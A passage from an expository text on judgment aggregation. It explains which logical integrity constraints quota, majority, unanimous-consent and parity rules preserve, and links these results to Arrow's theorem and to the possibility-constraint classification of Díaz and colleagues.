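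The theorem gives a new view of the dispute over spurious unanimity. In the vote on the safety device, premise-based voting turns the employees' ballots 1010, 0110 and 1100 into 1111, so the firm gives up the pay rise (issue 4) against everyone's wishes. The rule preserves the constraint p₁∧p₂∧p₃ ↔ p₄, as intended. But suppose the constraint is instead ¬p₄, because the firm's statutes forbid giving up the pay rise. Then the outcome violates the constraint even though all three ballots satisfy it. By the theorem, every rule that is not unanimous can violate some constraint as simple as this one.

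Someone who shares Mongin's doubts about unanimity could reply that the employees merely happened to agree, and that a firm with such a statute would not vote on the question. The definition of preservation can't distinguish these cases, because ballots record only answers, not reasons. The theorem is therefore a strong argument for unanimity only where a group has to choose its rule before it knows which constraints will bind it, since a firm that knows its constraint can choose a rule to suit it.

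### Neutrality between issues

A rule is issue-neutral exactly when it preserves every constraint of the form pⱼ↔pₖ. All ballots satisfy pⱼ↔pₖ exactly when issues j and k have the same column in the profile. To preserve the constraint, the rule must then give both issues the same answer, which is also what issue-neutrality requires.

Suppose three directors vote on whether to sign a lease and whether to pay the required deposit. Every director gives the same answer to both questions. If signing needs two votes and payment needs three, the ballots 11, 11 and 00 give 10, so the company signs the lease but refuses to pay the deposit. Every rule that violates issue-neutrality fails in this way for some pair of issues.

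Domain-neutrality corresponds in the same way to the constraints pⱼ↔¬pₖ. Under such a constraint, every voter gives opposite answers on the two issues, so the group must too. If two candidates compete for a post that has to be filled, the only rational ballots are 10 and 01. On the ballots 10, 10 and 01, a rule that requires unanimous support gives 00, and the post stays empty. The majority rule gives 10, and the first candidate is hired. But if there are two voters, who submit 10 and 01, each candidate has half the votes. A rule that requires more than half then gives 00, and a rule that accepts half gives 11. The majority rule therefore satisfies domain-neutrality only when the number of voters is odd.

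The three characterisations can be combined. A rule that satisfies unanimity and domain-neutrality preserves constraints such as p₁∧(p₂↔¬p₃), and a rule that satisfies all three axioms preserves every conjunction of literals and of constraints pⱼ↔pₖ and pⱼ↔¬pₖ. These are exactly the parity constraints on at most two issues at a time. The parity rule for an odd number of people therefore preserves them all, as does the majority rule.

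### Implications

Suppose a committee decides whether to spend at least 1,500 (issue 1) and whether to spend at least 1,000 (issue 2). Anyone who accepts the first must accept the second, so the constraint is p₁→p₂ and the only irrational ballot is 10. On the ballots 11, 01 and 00, the parity rule accepts issue 1, which has one supporter, and rejects issue 2, which has two. The outcome is 10, so a rule can satisfy unanimity and the two neutrality axioms without preserving implications.

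The missing property, *N-monotonicity*, requires that if the group accepts issue j in a profile, and issue k has all of j's supporters and at least one more in that profile, the group also accepts k. Ordinary monotonicity instead compares the same issue in two profiles. The two properties are equivalent for rules that are independent and issue-neutral.

Grandi and Endriss prove that a rule preserves every constraint of the form pⱼ→pₖ exactly when it satisfies issue-neutrality and N-monotonicity. Suppose a rule has both properties and every ballot satisfies p₁→p₂. Then everyone who supports issue 1 also supports issue 2. If the two issues have the same supporters, issue-neutrality ensures that the group gives them the same answer. If issue 2 has more supporters, N-monotonicity ensures that the group accepts issue 2 if it accepts issue 1. The outcome therefore satisfies p₁→p₂ in both cases.

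Conversely, suppose a rule preserves all implications. It also preserves p₁↔p₂, which is the conjunction of p₁→p₂ and p₂→p₁, so it is issue-neutral. In any profile where N-monotonicity applies to issues j and k, every ballot satisfies pⱼ→pₖ. The rule preserves this implication, so if the group accepts j it must also accept k, as the axiom requires.

A rule can preserve these implications and still be unattractive. In an example from Grandi, two people vote on two issues. The group rejects both issues if both people accept everything, and otherwise accepts both issues. The only outcomes are 11 and 00, so the rule never violates p₁→p₂ or p₂→p₁. But with the ballots 01 and 11 the group accepts issue 1, and if the first person then also accepts issue 1, the group rejects it. The rule violates monotonicity, independence and unanimity.

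Implications with one negated issue are harder to characterise. The constraint p₁→¬p₂ excludes the ballot 11, as when two proposals are incompatible. Domain-neutrality and N-monotonicity are not sufficient to preserve it. Suppose we change the majority rule for three people and two issues so that the ballots 10, 01 and 00 produce the outcome 11. The two issues' columns are neither identical nor opposite, nobody accepts both issues, and neither issue has a unanimous answer. The changed rule therefore satisfies unanimity, both neutrality axioms and N-monotonicity, although it accepts two incompatible proposals.

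Grandi shows that domain-neutrality is sufficient when the rule is also independent and monotonic. Suppose such a rule accepts issue 1 on the ballots 10, 01 and 00. If the third person switches to 10, the group still accepts issue 1 by monotonicity. The columns are now opposite, so by domain-neutrality the group rejects issue 2. Nobody has changed their answer to issue 2, so by independence the group also rejected it before the switch. The same argument works in general, and a similar one covers ¬p₁→p₂. These axioms are not necessary, since a rule can preserve such constraints without being independent.

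### Axioms that no language characterises

Independence helps to preserve some constraints, but no language L makes CR[L] equal to the class of independent rules. Suppose L contains a constraint φ that some ballots satisfy and others violate. Let B* be a ballot that violates φ, and consider the constant rule that returns B* for every profile. This rule is independent because its outcome on each issue never changes. But even when every submitted ballot satisfies φ, the outcome violates it, so the rule does not preserve φ and is not in CR[L].

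L can therefore contain only tautologies and contradictions. Every rule preserves those, so CR[L] contains all rules, including many that are not independent. This contradicts the assumption about L.

The constant rule is also anonymous and monotonic, so the same proof applies to both axioms. The last step requires only a rule that lacks the property in question. A dictatorship is not anonymous, and the parity rule for three people is not monotonic.

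Grandi and Endriss also use the constant rule for N-monotonicity, but that proof has a gap. With two issues, the constant outcome 10 violates N-monotonicity whenever issue 2 has all the supporters of issue 1 and one more. Their conclusion is still correct. If the ballot with only 0s or the ballot with only 1s violates φ, the constant rule with that outcome is N-monotonic and does not preserve φ. If both satisfy φ, let the rule return B*, which violates φ, when everyone rejects every issue, and reject every issue in all other profiles. In the first case all columns are identical, so the axiom requires nothing. The rule is therefore N-monotonic, but it does not preserve φ.

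In 2010 Grandi and Endriss explained the negative results by observing that collective rationality restricts the outcome only "in view of a single profile at a time". To make this precise, suppose two rules preserve L. A rule that uses one of them in some profiles and the other in the rest also preserves L, because each outcome satisfies the constraints for its own profile.

Such combinations do not always preserve independence or monotonicity. The rules that copy judge 1 and judge 3 each have both properties. Suppose a court copies judge 1 when exactly one judge accepts issue 1, and copies judge 3 otherwise. On the ballots 11, 00 and 00, the outcome is 11. If judge 2 switches to 10, the outcome becomes 00. The court now rejects issue 1 because it gained a supporter, which violates monotonicity, and its answer on issue 2 changes although no judge's did, which violates independence. Anonymity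 can be lost in the same way. A court that accepts everything when judge 1 accepts issue 1, and rejects everything otherwise, is not anonymous, although it combines two constant rules that are.

An axiom that concerns one profile at a time may still not correspond to any constraint language. N-monotonicity is an example, because it does not apply to issues with identical supporters, whereas preserving the constraint p₁→p₂ restricts the outcome in that case too. Without the requirement of an extra supporter, the axiom includes issue-neutrality and is equivalent to preserving all implications pⱼ→pₖ.

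### Is the unanimity theorem trivial?

The results for unanimity and the two neutrality axioms follow almost directly from the definitions. In *Lifting Integrity Constraints*, a lecture for students, Endriss (2015) conceded that the theorem on cubes is "technically almost trivial". He defended it as a conceptual link between two seemingly unrelated subjects, the syntax of logical formulas and a basic principle of economics.

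This defence is reasonable but limited, because the link depends less on syntax than it appears to. Since languages are closed under logical equivalence, a cube is effectively a set of ballots with fixed answers to some issues and no restriction on the others, so it does not connect one issue with another. The court's constraint, the budget limit and transitivity all involve clauses with three literals. None of the characterised languages contains such clauses, so these theorems alone do not resolve the classical paradoxes.

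The negative results are more informative. They imply that none of independence, anonymity and monotonicity is equivalent to preserving some set of constraints. A defender of independence therefore needs an argument other than coherence, such as the protection it gives against manipulation when combined with monotonicity. The constraints preserved by rules with these properties also have to be studied within a narrower class of rules, such as quota rules.

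Endriss described the relation between these results and the agenda theorems as an open question. Both connect axioms with the structure of a problem, but the agenda theorems usually concern several axioms together, while most of the results on languages concern one. In *Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints*, Endriss (2018) extended the framework by allowing the constraint on the individuals to differ from the constraint on the outcome. *Social Choice Methods for Database Aggregation* (2019) adapted the theorem on conjunctions of literals to first-order logic.

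### Neutrality among independent rules

A recent theorem shows how much more preservation can reveal about a rule already known to be independent. In *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?*, Polyakov (2026) considers people who choose the better option from every pair. Their choices may form cycles, so every string of answers is a possible ballot. His rules are *local*, which means independent, and if everyone submits the same ballot, the rule returns it. Together these conditions imply unanimity on every pair. He calls a rule *neutral* if renaming the options in every ballot renames them in the same way in the outcome.

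Polyakov asks which sets of ballots a rule preserves, meaning that the outcome belongs to the set whenever all the ballots do. He treats cubes, the sets that only fix the answers for certain pairs, as trivial. Every unanimous rule preserves them. A class of sets is *symmetric* if renaming the options always turns a set in the class into a set in the class. For any finite number of options that is at least five, he proves that a local rule is neutral exactly when it preserves every set in some symmetric class that contains at least one nontrivial set.

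One direction follows from the earlier theorems. A local and neutral rule satisfies issue-neutrality and domain-neutrality as well as unanimity. For any two ballots, such as a ranking and its reverse, literals describe the pairs on which they agree, and constraints of the form pⱼ↔pₖ or pⱼ↔¬pₖ describe the pairs on which they differ. The rule preserves all these constraints, so it preserves the set containing just the two ballots. Together, these two-ballot sets form a symmetric class. The converse is much harder, and Polyakov derives it from Post's classification of the functions that turn strings of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1.

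He also shows that every local and neutral rule preserves the same sets as one of four rules for three people:

- a dictatorship;
- the majority rule;
- the parity rule;
- the majority rule with the first person's answers reversed.

The last of these rules is sensible if the first person is usually wrong. If the other two are each right with probability α above one half, and the first is right with probability 1−α, no local and neutral rule is more likely to reach the correct decision than this one.

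Arrow's theorem for five or more options follows from this list. The rankings form a nontrivial symmetric set, so a local rule that preserves them must be neutral. On the Condorcet ballots 111, 100 and 010, the majority outcome is 110 and the parity outcome is 001. Both are cycles, which rules out two of the four possibilities. The rule with reversed answers preserves a set only if the majority and parity rules both do, so it fails too, leaving only dictatorship.

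With three options, preserving a symmetric set no longer guarantees neutrality. For example, suppose two people compare a with b, b with c, and a with c. The group adopts their judgment on each pair where they agree and follows the cycle 110 where they disagree. This rule is local and preserves the set {110, 001}, which contains both cycles and stays the same under any renaming of the options. But it is not neutral, because exchanging a and b turns its default, 110, into 001.

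## Which constraints majority, quota and other independent rules preserve, 2007 to 2019

Neither anonymity, independence nor monotonicity is equivalent to preserving any set of constraints. But only one family of rules satisfies all three axioms, and we can determine which constraints each rule in it preserves just by counting votes.

### Quota rules

Under a *quota rule*, each issue j has a quota qⱼ, and the group accepts the issue when at least qⱼ of the n individuals accept it. Quotas may differ between issues. If the quota is 0, the group always accepts the issue, and if it is n+1, the group never does.

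In 2007 Dietrich and List proved that a rule is anonymous, independent and monotonic exactly when it is a quota rule. Endriss gives a short proof. Independence means that the group's answer on an issue depends only on who accepts that issue, and anonymity means that it depends only on how many people do. Monotonicity means that if a certain number of supporters is enough, so is any larger number, so the quota is the smallest number that is enough.

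A quota rule satisfies issue-neutrality exactly when all its quotas are equal. Suppose k people accept only issue 1 and the other n−k accept only issue 2. Domain-neutrality requires the group to accept exactly one of the two issues for every k, so q₁+q₂ = n+1. With three or more issues, the same equation holds for every pair, so every quota is (n+1)/2. The number of people must then be odd, and the rule is the majority rule. With only two issues, quotas of 1 and n also satisfy the equation, so issue-neutrality is needed to exclude them. Grandi and Endriss therefore include both neutrality axioms in their characterisation of majority voting, which extends May's 1952 theorem for a single question.

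### Counting votes against a clause

Suppose everyone's ballot satisfies a clause with k literals. The outcome violates the clause only if the group accepts every issue negated in it and rejects every other issue in it. A person's answer to one of these issues is *wrong* if it makes the issue's literal false, and *right* otherwise.

To accept a negated issue j, the group needs at least qⱼ wrong answers. To reject an issue that is not negated, it needs at least n−qⱼ+1 wrong answers, because at most qⱼ−1 people may accept the issue. But a person whose ballot satisfies the clause gives at most k−1 wrong answers, so there are at most n(k−1) in total. The rule therefore preserves the clause if

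(sum of qⱼ over the negated issues) + (sum of n−qⱼ+1 over the other issues) > n(k−1).

If the inequality fails, there is usually a paradox. We can construct one by giving each issue just enough wrong answers to produce the unwanted result. This leaves at least n of the nk answers, which can all be right. We assign the first issue's right answers to the first people in a queue, the second issue's to the next people, and so on, until everyone has at least one. Every ballot then satisfies the clause, but the outcome violates it.

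This construction fails only if a negated issue in the clause has quota n+1 or an unnegated one has quota 0. The group's answer on that issue then always satisfies the clause, so the rule preserves it. Grandi and Endriss prove the condition in this form and note that Dietrich and List had a corresponding result for agendas.

Suppose three people may fund at most two of three projects. The constraint ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨¬p₃ has three negated issues, so the quotas must add up to more than 3×2 = 6:

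| Quotas | Sum | Preserves the limit? | Outcome on the ballots 110, 101, 011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 (majority) | 6 | No | 111 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 7 | Yes | 011 |
| 3, 3, 3 (unanimous consent) | 9 | Yes | 000 |

The committee can thus stay within its budget by requiring unanimity for just one project, but this disadvantages that project. If all quotas are equal, each must exceed two thirds of the votes. With thirty members, the smallest quota that works is 21. By the same bound, five judges who require four votes for every proposition never contradict themselves on the contract agenda, although they may leave questions open.

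Requirements to accept at least one proposal need low quotas instead. If a board of thirty must keep at least one of three clinics open, the constraint is p₁∨p₂∨p₃, and a quota shared by all three clinics must be at most 10. If the board must also close at least one clinic, the three quotas must add up to less than 33 to meet the first requirement and more than 60 to meet the second. The same conflict arises for any board of two or more people, so no quota rule preserves all clauses with three literals. The board can satisfy both requirements only with constant quotas, which fix a decision regardless of the votes, for example by always keeping the first clinic open and always closing the second.

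Clauses that mix positive and negative literals can allow other combinations of quotas. In an example from Grandi and Endriss, a committee votes on a university building, a sports centre and more catering. Anyone who accepts both buildings must accept the catering, because the existing canteens could not meet the extra demand. The constraint is ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃. For three members and majority voting, the sum is 2+2+2 = 6, which is too small, and the ballots 010, 100 and 111 produce the outcome 110, which violates the constraint. If one vote is enough for the catering, the sum rises to 7 and the constraint is preserved. Any majorities for the two buildings share at least one member, who must also accept the catering and so provides the one vote it needs.

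### Majority voting and clauses with two literals

Grandi and Endriss prove that for an odd number of people, three or more, the majority rule preserves a constraint exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals each.

One half of the proof uses the same overlap between majorities. If the majority outcome violated a clause with two literals, one majority would make the first literal false and another would make the second false. Any two majorities share a member, and that person's ballot would violate the clause. Majority voting therefore preserves every constraint when there are only two issues.

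The other half constructs a paradox for any constraint that is not equivalent to such a conjunction. Call a set of answers to some of the issues a *minimal falsifying assignment* if no rational ballot contains all of them, but dropping any one leaves a set that some rational ballot contains. Every irrational ballot contains such an assignment, because we can keep deleting answers from the ballot as long as the remaining ones cannot all occur on a rational ballot. The constraint is therefore equivalent to a conjunction of clauses, each excluding one minimal falsifying assignment. Since the constraint is not equivalent to a conjunction of clauses with at most two literals, at least one of these assignments has three or more answers.

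Person 1 reverses one answer in the assignment and keeps the rest, person 2 reverses only a second answer, and person 3 reverses only a third. Because the assignment is minimal, each of them can complete the resulting answers to a rational ballot. Any further people copy the first three in rotation, so with five people, two reverse the first answer, two the second and one the third. Only a minority rejects any one answer in the assignment, so the majority outcome contains the whole assignment and is irrational.

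In the contract case, the minimal falsifying assignment with three answers accepts p and q and rejects liability (110). Reversing each answer in turn gives 010, 100 and 111, the ballots of the three judges.

The *Ostrogorski paradox*, one of the classical cases that Grandi expresses as constraints, has the same source. Suppose five voters each support a party exactly when they agree with it on at least two of three topics. Their answers on the three topics and then on the party are 1000, 0100, 0010, 1111 and 1111. The party's position wins on every topic by three votes to two, but the party loses the election by the same margin. This constraint includes the clause ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₄, which has three literals and cannot be shortened.

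With an even number of people, the constraints that majority rule preserves depend on how it treats ties. A rule that accepts an issue with at least half the votes preserves p₁∨p₂ but not ¬p₁∨¬p₂, and a rule that requires more than half does the reverse. If two candidates for one post each get half the votes, the first rule accepts both and the second accepts neither. Both rules preserve implications such as p₁→p₂, as does any rule with the same quota for every issue.

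The proof for majority voting extends to other quota rules. Suppose everyone satisfies a clause that excludes a minimal falsifying assignment, but the outcome violates it. We can change the answers that satisfy the clause until each person has exactly one left. The outcome still violates the clause because quota rules are monotonic. Because the falsifying assignment is minimal, each person's answers can be completed to a rational ballot, so the rule does not preserve the constraint either. A quota rule therefore preserves a constraint exactly when it preserves every clause of this kind.

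For the contract constraint, this gives three conditions on the quotas, if none of them is constant. The clauses ¬p₃∨p₁ and ¬p₃∨p₂ require q₁ and q₂ to be no larger than q₃. The clause ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃ requires q₁+q₂ to be at least n+q₃. Together they imply that all three quotas equal n, so the court must require unanimous consent on every question. This agrees with Dokow and Holzman's finding that every independent and unanimous rule on the contract agenda is an oligarchy, since the only anonymous oligarchy includes everyone.

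### The median property

In 2007 Nehring and Puppe showed that the majority outcome is always consistent on exactly those agendas whose minimally inconsistent sets have at most two members. Such agendas have the *median property*. A minimal falsifying assignment corresponds to a minimally inconsistent set, so the theorem on two-literal clauses restates this result for constraints. The name comes from median spaces, in which any three points have a point that lies between each pair of them. For three ballots, that point is the majority outcome, because it agrees with any two of the ballots wherever they agree with each other.

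Endriss concludes that only very simple agendas have the median property and that it is hard to determine whether a given agenda does. This problem is complete for a complexity class that contains NP and is probably larger.

A group whose agenda lacks the property may still reach a consistent majority outcome if its members' opinions are suitably restricted. Dietrich and List showed in 2010 that the majority outcome is consistent if every minimally inconsistent set with two or more members contains two propositions that nobody accepts together. If every proposition in such a set had a majority, the majorities for these two would overlap, so someone would accept both. On the contract agenda, only the set {p, q, ¬(p∧q)} could violate the condition. It does so in the contract case, because each of its three pairs has one judge who accepts both propositions. If no judge had found a contract while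 denying liability, for instance, the majority outcome would have been consistent. Endriss thinks such restrictions are less intuitive than the comparable one for rankings, in which voters' preferences follow a common order from left to right. A court also cannot ensure that its judges' opinions meet the condition.

### Rankings decided by quotas

A rule for rankings is *imposed* if, for some pair of options a and b, the group ranks a above b in every profile. Grandi and Endriss use quotas to show that if there are at least two voters and three options, and neither the voters nor the group may rank options as equal, then every anonymous, independent and monotonic rule for rankings is imposed.

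For any two options a and b, any subset of the voters could be the ones who rank a above b, so the proof that such rules have quotas also works when the ballots are rankings. Let q(ab) be the number of votes needed for the group to rank a above b, and suppose that the rule is not imposed. Then no quota is 0, and none is n+1, since a group that never ranked a above b would always rank b above a.

The group must choose exactly one of the two orders for each pair, so q(ab)+q(ba) = n+1. Three options form three pairs, so their six quotas add up to 3n+3. The group must also avoid the cycle in which a is above b, b above c, and c above a. The clause that rules out this cycle has three negated literals, so q(ab)+q(bc)+q(ca) must be at least 2n+1. The reverse cycle gives the same bound for the other three quotas, so all six must add up to at least 4n+2. This is larger than 3n+3 whenever n is at least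 2, so no quotas can meet both requirements with two or more voters.

Imposed rules do exist. For example, a group with an odd number of voters could always rank alternative a first and order b and c by majority. This rule is anonymous, independent and monotonic, but it ranks a first even when every voter ranks a last.

Arrow's theorem assumes unanimity instead of anonymity and monotonicity, and concludes that there is a dictator. The theorem on imposed rankings follows from it. If a rule is not imposed, each option beats each other option in some profile. It also does so when all voters prefer it, by monotonicity and independence, so the rule is unanimous. The rule then has a dictator by Arrow's theorem, so it cannot be anonymous. The quota theorem is weaker than Arrow's because it does not cover rules that give voters different weights. Grandi and Endriss acknowledge that their method can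 produce weaker results than known ones, but defend it for its generality. Another advantage is that it reduces the problem to arithmetic with six numbers, whereas the usual proofs follow winning coalitions from one pair of options to the next.

### Unanimous consent, parity and mixed rules

Under unanimous consent, every quota is n, so the quota condition for a clause with h unnegated literals simplifies to h > n(h−1). With two or more people, this holds exactly when h is 0 or 1. A clause with at most one unnegated literal is a *Horn clause*, so unanimous consent preserves exactly the conjunctions of Horn clauses. The contract constraint and the budget limit are of this kind. The ranking constraint is not, because it contains the clause p₁∨p₂∨¬p₃.

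Logicians and computer scientists had studied the same correspondences without voting in mind. Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains*, list several of them and credit the last two in this table to Schaefer:

| Rule | Constraints it preserves |
|---|---|
| Accept if everyone accepts | Conjunctions of clauses with at most one literal that is not negated (Horn) |
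| Accept if at least one person accepts | Conjunctions of clauses with at most one negated literal |
| Majority of three | Conjunctions of clauses with at most two literals |
| Parity rule for three | Conjunctions of parity requirements (affine) |

A group can also use different methods for different issues. Suppose a council votes on two schools (issues 1 and 3) and a bus service (issue 2), and anyone who wants exactly one of the schools must also want the bus. The constraint is (¬p₁∨p₂∨p₃)∧(p₁∨p₂∨¬p₃), which is not a conjunction of Horn clauses. The outcome still satisfies it if the council opens a school only when everyone wants it and runs the bus when anyone does. If only one school opens, someone accepted that school and rejected the other, so that person must have accepted the bus.

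If the second question instead asks whether to do *without* the bus, ¬p₂ replaces p₂ throughout and the constraint becomes Horn. Díaz and colleagues call this replacement *renaming*. They call a formula *renamable Horn* if renaming some of its issues turns all its clauses into Horn clauses.

Every constraint that majority voting preserves is renamable Horn, provided that at least one ballot satisfies it. To show this, we can take a rational ballot and rename the issues it accepts. Each clause has a literal that is true on this ballot, and after the renaming that literal is negated, so a clause with at most two literals has at most one that is not negated. Whenever majority voting preserves a constraint, the group could therefore also preserve it by treating the chosen ballot as the default and departing from it on an issue only when everyone wants to. This is usually less attractive than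 majority voting, since one person can block any departure.

### Constraints that permit a rule without a dictator

Díaz and colleagues then ask which constraints permit any independent and unanimous rule other than a dictatorship. Like Dokow and Holzman, they assume that each issue receives a yes on some rational ballot and a no on another. Such a rule exists exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a formula of at least one of three types, which they call *possibility integrity constraints*:

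- *Separable* formulas, whose issues fall into two groups such that no clause contains issues from both.
- *Affine* formulas, which consist of parity requirements.
- *Renamable partially Horn* formulas, in which only some of the issues have to behave as they do in a Horn formula.

If a formula is separable, person 1 can decide the issues in one group and person 2 can decide those in the other. If it is affine, three people can use the parity rule.

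A formula is *partially Horn* if there is a non-empty set of issues, V₀, such that every clause containing only issues from V₀ is a Horn clause, and issues from V₀ occur only negated in all other clauses. Two people can then preserve the constraint by accepting an issue in V₀ only if both accept it, and adopting person 1's answer on all other issues. Unanimous consent preserves the Horn clauses on V₀. In any other clause, at least one literal is true on person 1's ballot. If that literal concerns an issue outside V₀, it stays true because the group adopts person 1's answer. If it is a negated issue from V₀, person 1 rejects the issue, so the group does too. A formula is *renamable* partially Horn if renaming gives it this form.

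The proof that there are no other types starts from a result implicit in Dokow and Holzman's work. If a constraint permits a non-dictatorial rule for a group of any size, it permits one for two people or the parity rule for three. This greatly reduces the search, because with two people unanimity leaves only four ways to decide an issue: accept it if both people do, accept it if either does, copy person 1, or copy person 2.

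Suppose first that a rule for two people copies person 1's answers on some issues and person 2's on the rest. Any rational answers to the first group of issues can then occur together with any rational answers to the second, so the constraint can be written as a separable formula.

Now suppose the rule combines the two people's answers on at least one issue. It may still copy person 1 on some issues and person 2 on others. Applying it to the ballots A and B, first in that order and then in reverse, gives two rational outcomes that agree on the combined issues. Applying the rule to these two outcomes, in the order they were produced, gives A's answers on all the copied issues and leaves the combined ones unchanged. Swapping the names "accept" and "reject" on each issue decided by "accept if either does" then turns that rule into "accept if both do".

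Let V₀ be the set of combined issues. If an answer to the remaining issues is compatible with certain acceptances in V₀, it is also compatible with any subset of them, as long as the answers within V₀ are still consistent with each other. The constraint therefore needs only two kinds of condition. Some restrict V₀ alone, and these can be Horn clauses because unanimous consent preserves them. The others restrict the remaining issues when certain issues in V₀ are accepted. Written as clauses, these contain issues from V₀ only in negated form, so the formula is partially Horn.

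The theorem can be tried out on rankings of three options. Their constraint is

(¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃) ∧ (p₁∨p₂∨¬p₃).

Any shorter clause would exclude a genuine ranking, so there is essentially only one way to write the constraint as a conjunction of clauses. It is not separable, because both clauses contain all three issues. It is not affine, because it allows six rankings and six is not a power of two. It is also not partially Horn after any renaming. Whatever the renaming, every issue is negated in one clause and not in the other, so V₀ would have to contain all three issues. Both clauses would then have to be Horn, with at most two unnegated literals between them, but there are always three. Arrow's theorem for three options without ties therefore follows from the form of these two clauses.

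Díaz and colleagues use the same constraint, with the answers to one issue reversed, as their example of a constraint that allows only dictatorships. They verify this by checking all 4³ = 64 ways two people could decide the three issues.

### When one person still decides most issues

A possibility constraint may permit only rules that are close to a dictatorship. Díaz and colleagues give the example

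(¬p₁∨p₂∨p₃∨p₄) ∧ (¬p₂∨¬p₃∨¬p₄).

Suppose a firm must decide whether to launch a product (issue 1) and whether to open each of three plants (the other issues). The launch requires at least one plant, and the firm cannot afford all three. Issue 1 occurs only negated in the formula for these constraints, so the formula is partially Horn with V₀ containing just that issue. If the firm has two directors, one can choose the plants, while the launch requires the consent of both.

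The firm cannot do much better with an independent and unanimous rule. When everyone wants the launch, they must choose at least one and at most two of the three plants, and the only independent and unanimous rules for this choice are dictatorships. By independence, the person who chooses the plants in these profiles also chooses them in all others.

Díaz and colleagues therefore also study *locally non-dictatorial* rules, under which no single person's answer always decides any issue. A constraint permits such a rule exactly when three people can decide each issue by unanimous consent, acceptance by at least one person, majority or parity. These methods all treat the three people alike, so these are also the constraints that permit an anonymous rule. The formulas for these constraints divide the issues into three sets, some of which may be empty. Issues in the first set behave like those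 in V₀ after renaming. Issues in the third set occur in parity requirements, which may be conditional on issues in the first set. Each clause contains at most two issues from the second set, and no clause contains issues from both the second and the third.

This test is more useful for a committee than asking whether a rule without a dictator exists, because it excludes rules that let one member control all the important questions. But a rule can pass it and still be unattractive. On the contract constraint, unanimous consent passes even though it lets any one judge block a finding of liability.

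### How quickly a computer can recognise these formulas

Díaz and colleagues show how to check whether a formula is renamable partially Horn in time proportional to its length. Their method avoids searching through every V₀ and every renaming. With m issues, such a search would have 2ᵐ−1 non-empty sets V₀ to try, even before counting the renamings.

Two points in a graph represent each issue, one for putting it in V₀ and renaming it, the other for putting it in V₀ without renaming it. Arrows record which choices force others. Suppose a clause contains p₁ and ¬p₂, and p₁ goes into V₀ without renaming. Since p₁ is not negated, every issue in the clause must belong to V₀, and every other literal must be negated. So p₂ must also go into V₀ without renaming. If arrows lead from each of an issue's two points to the other, the issue cannot belong to V₀, because either choice would force its opposite.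 The formula has the required form exactly when at least one issue is free of this conflict.

The test examines a formula as it is written, and the same constraint can take many forms. With three issues, p₁↔p₂ is equivalent to

(¬p₁∨p₂∨p₃) ∧ (¬p₁∨p₂∨¬p₃) ∧ (p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃) ∧ (p₁∨¬p₂∨¬p₃).

This longer version fits none of the three types, although majority voting preserves the constraint. The opposite error can occur if the constraint allows only one answer on an issue. Adding the clause ¬p₄ to the ranking constraint makes the formula partially Horn, with V₀ containing only issue 4. But everyone must reject issue 4, so a dictator still decides all the other issues. Díaz and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and doubt that an efficient algorithm could detect them in general.

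If the input is instead a list of all rational ballots, a second algorithm determines in polynomial time whether a non-dictatorial rule exists and, if so, constructs a formula of one of the three types. However, the list can be exponentially longer than a formula for the same constraint.

### Some rules and all rules

Endriss described the relation between the results on constraint languages and the agenda theorems as an open question. The two are hard to relate partly because Dokow and Holzman's agenda theorem determines whether *some* rule with certain properties works for a given problem, while the results on languages usually determine which constraints *every* rule with certain properties preserves.

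In his handbook chapter, Endriss connects these questions with different kinds of designers. An economist designing a procedure for one institution needs to know whether a suitable rule exists. A software designer may know only roughly how a platform's users will make decisions, and so needs a guarantee that covers all the rules they might choose.

He also presents an agenda theorem of the second kind, which he proved with Grandi and Porello. It covers all rules that are unanimous, anonymous, neutral and independent and that accept exactly one of each proposition and its negation. These rules are all consistent on an agenda exactly when each minimally inconsistent set with more than one member consists of two propositions, each equivalent to the negation of the other. For ballots, this means that the constraint must be a conjunction of literals and of formulas such as pⱼ↔pₖ and pⱼ↔¬pₖ. Unanimity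 and the two neutrality axioms already guarantee that a rule preserves these constraints, so adding anonymity and independence does not extend the guarantee. Adding monotonicity as well leaves only majority voting and extends the guarantee to all clauses with two literals.

The 2019 theorem brings the two families closer by restating Dokow and Holzman's condition in terms of clauses. Their condition concerns chains of entailment. When the chains are incomplete, Dokow and Holzman construct a rule by dividing the answers into two classes, and the issues with one answer in each class serve as V₀. One can therefore check the form of a suitable formula instead of tracing the chains.

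However, the possibility constraints do not form a language in Grandi and Endriss's sense, because the conjunction of two possibility constraints may not be a possibility constraint. Unanimous consent preserves ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨p₃, and the rule that accepts an issue with at least one vote preserves p₁∨p₂∨¬p₃. The conjunction of these two clauses is the ranking constraint, which leaves only dictatorships. Different possibility constraints thus need different rules, and no list of axioms can characterise the rules that work for each of them. Every clause with two or more literals is a possibility constraint, so a rule that preserved all possibility constraints would preserve every constraint.

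The theorem also covers only independent rules, unlike the results on languages. A rule that is not independent can easily avoid having a dictator by copying different people's ballots in different profiles. Díaz and colleagues show that, apart from some trivial cases, a constraint permits an independent and unanimous rule that is not even a generalised dictatorship exactly when it permits one that is not a dictatorship. One exception is a constraint with only two rational ballots, where unanimity ensures that any rational outcome is somebody's ballot.

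## Rules that preserve every constraint, 2013 to 2014

A generalised dictatorship preserves every constraint, because its outcome is always some individual's ballot. Grandi and Endriss prove that no other rule does.

Suppose a rule is not a generalised dictatorship. Then in some profile the outcome differs from each individual's ballot on at least one issue. For each individual, take one such issue and the literal for it that is true on their ballot, and so false on the outcome. Joining these literals with "or" gives a clause that every ballot satisfies, because each ballot makes its own literal true. The outcome makes all the literals false, so the rule does not preserve this clause.

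When a majority of the committee funds all three projects, the construction runs as follows:

| | Ballot | Issue on which 111 differs | Literal true on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 110 | 3 | ¬p₃ |
| Member 2 | 101 | 2 | ¬p₂ |
| Member 3 | 011 | 1 | ¬p₁ |

The clause is the budget limit, ¬p₁∨¬p₂∨¬p₃. In the contract case, the ballots 111, 010 and 100 and the majority outcome 110 give p₃∨¬p₁∨¬p₂, which rules out finding a contract and a breach without liability. If the court instead accepts a proposition only when all three judges do, the outcome is 000. This respects the law but violates p₁∨p₂, because the court rejects both conditions although every judge accepts at least one.

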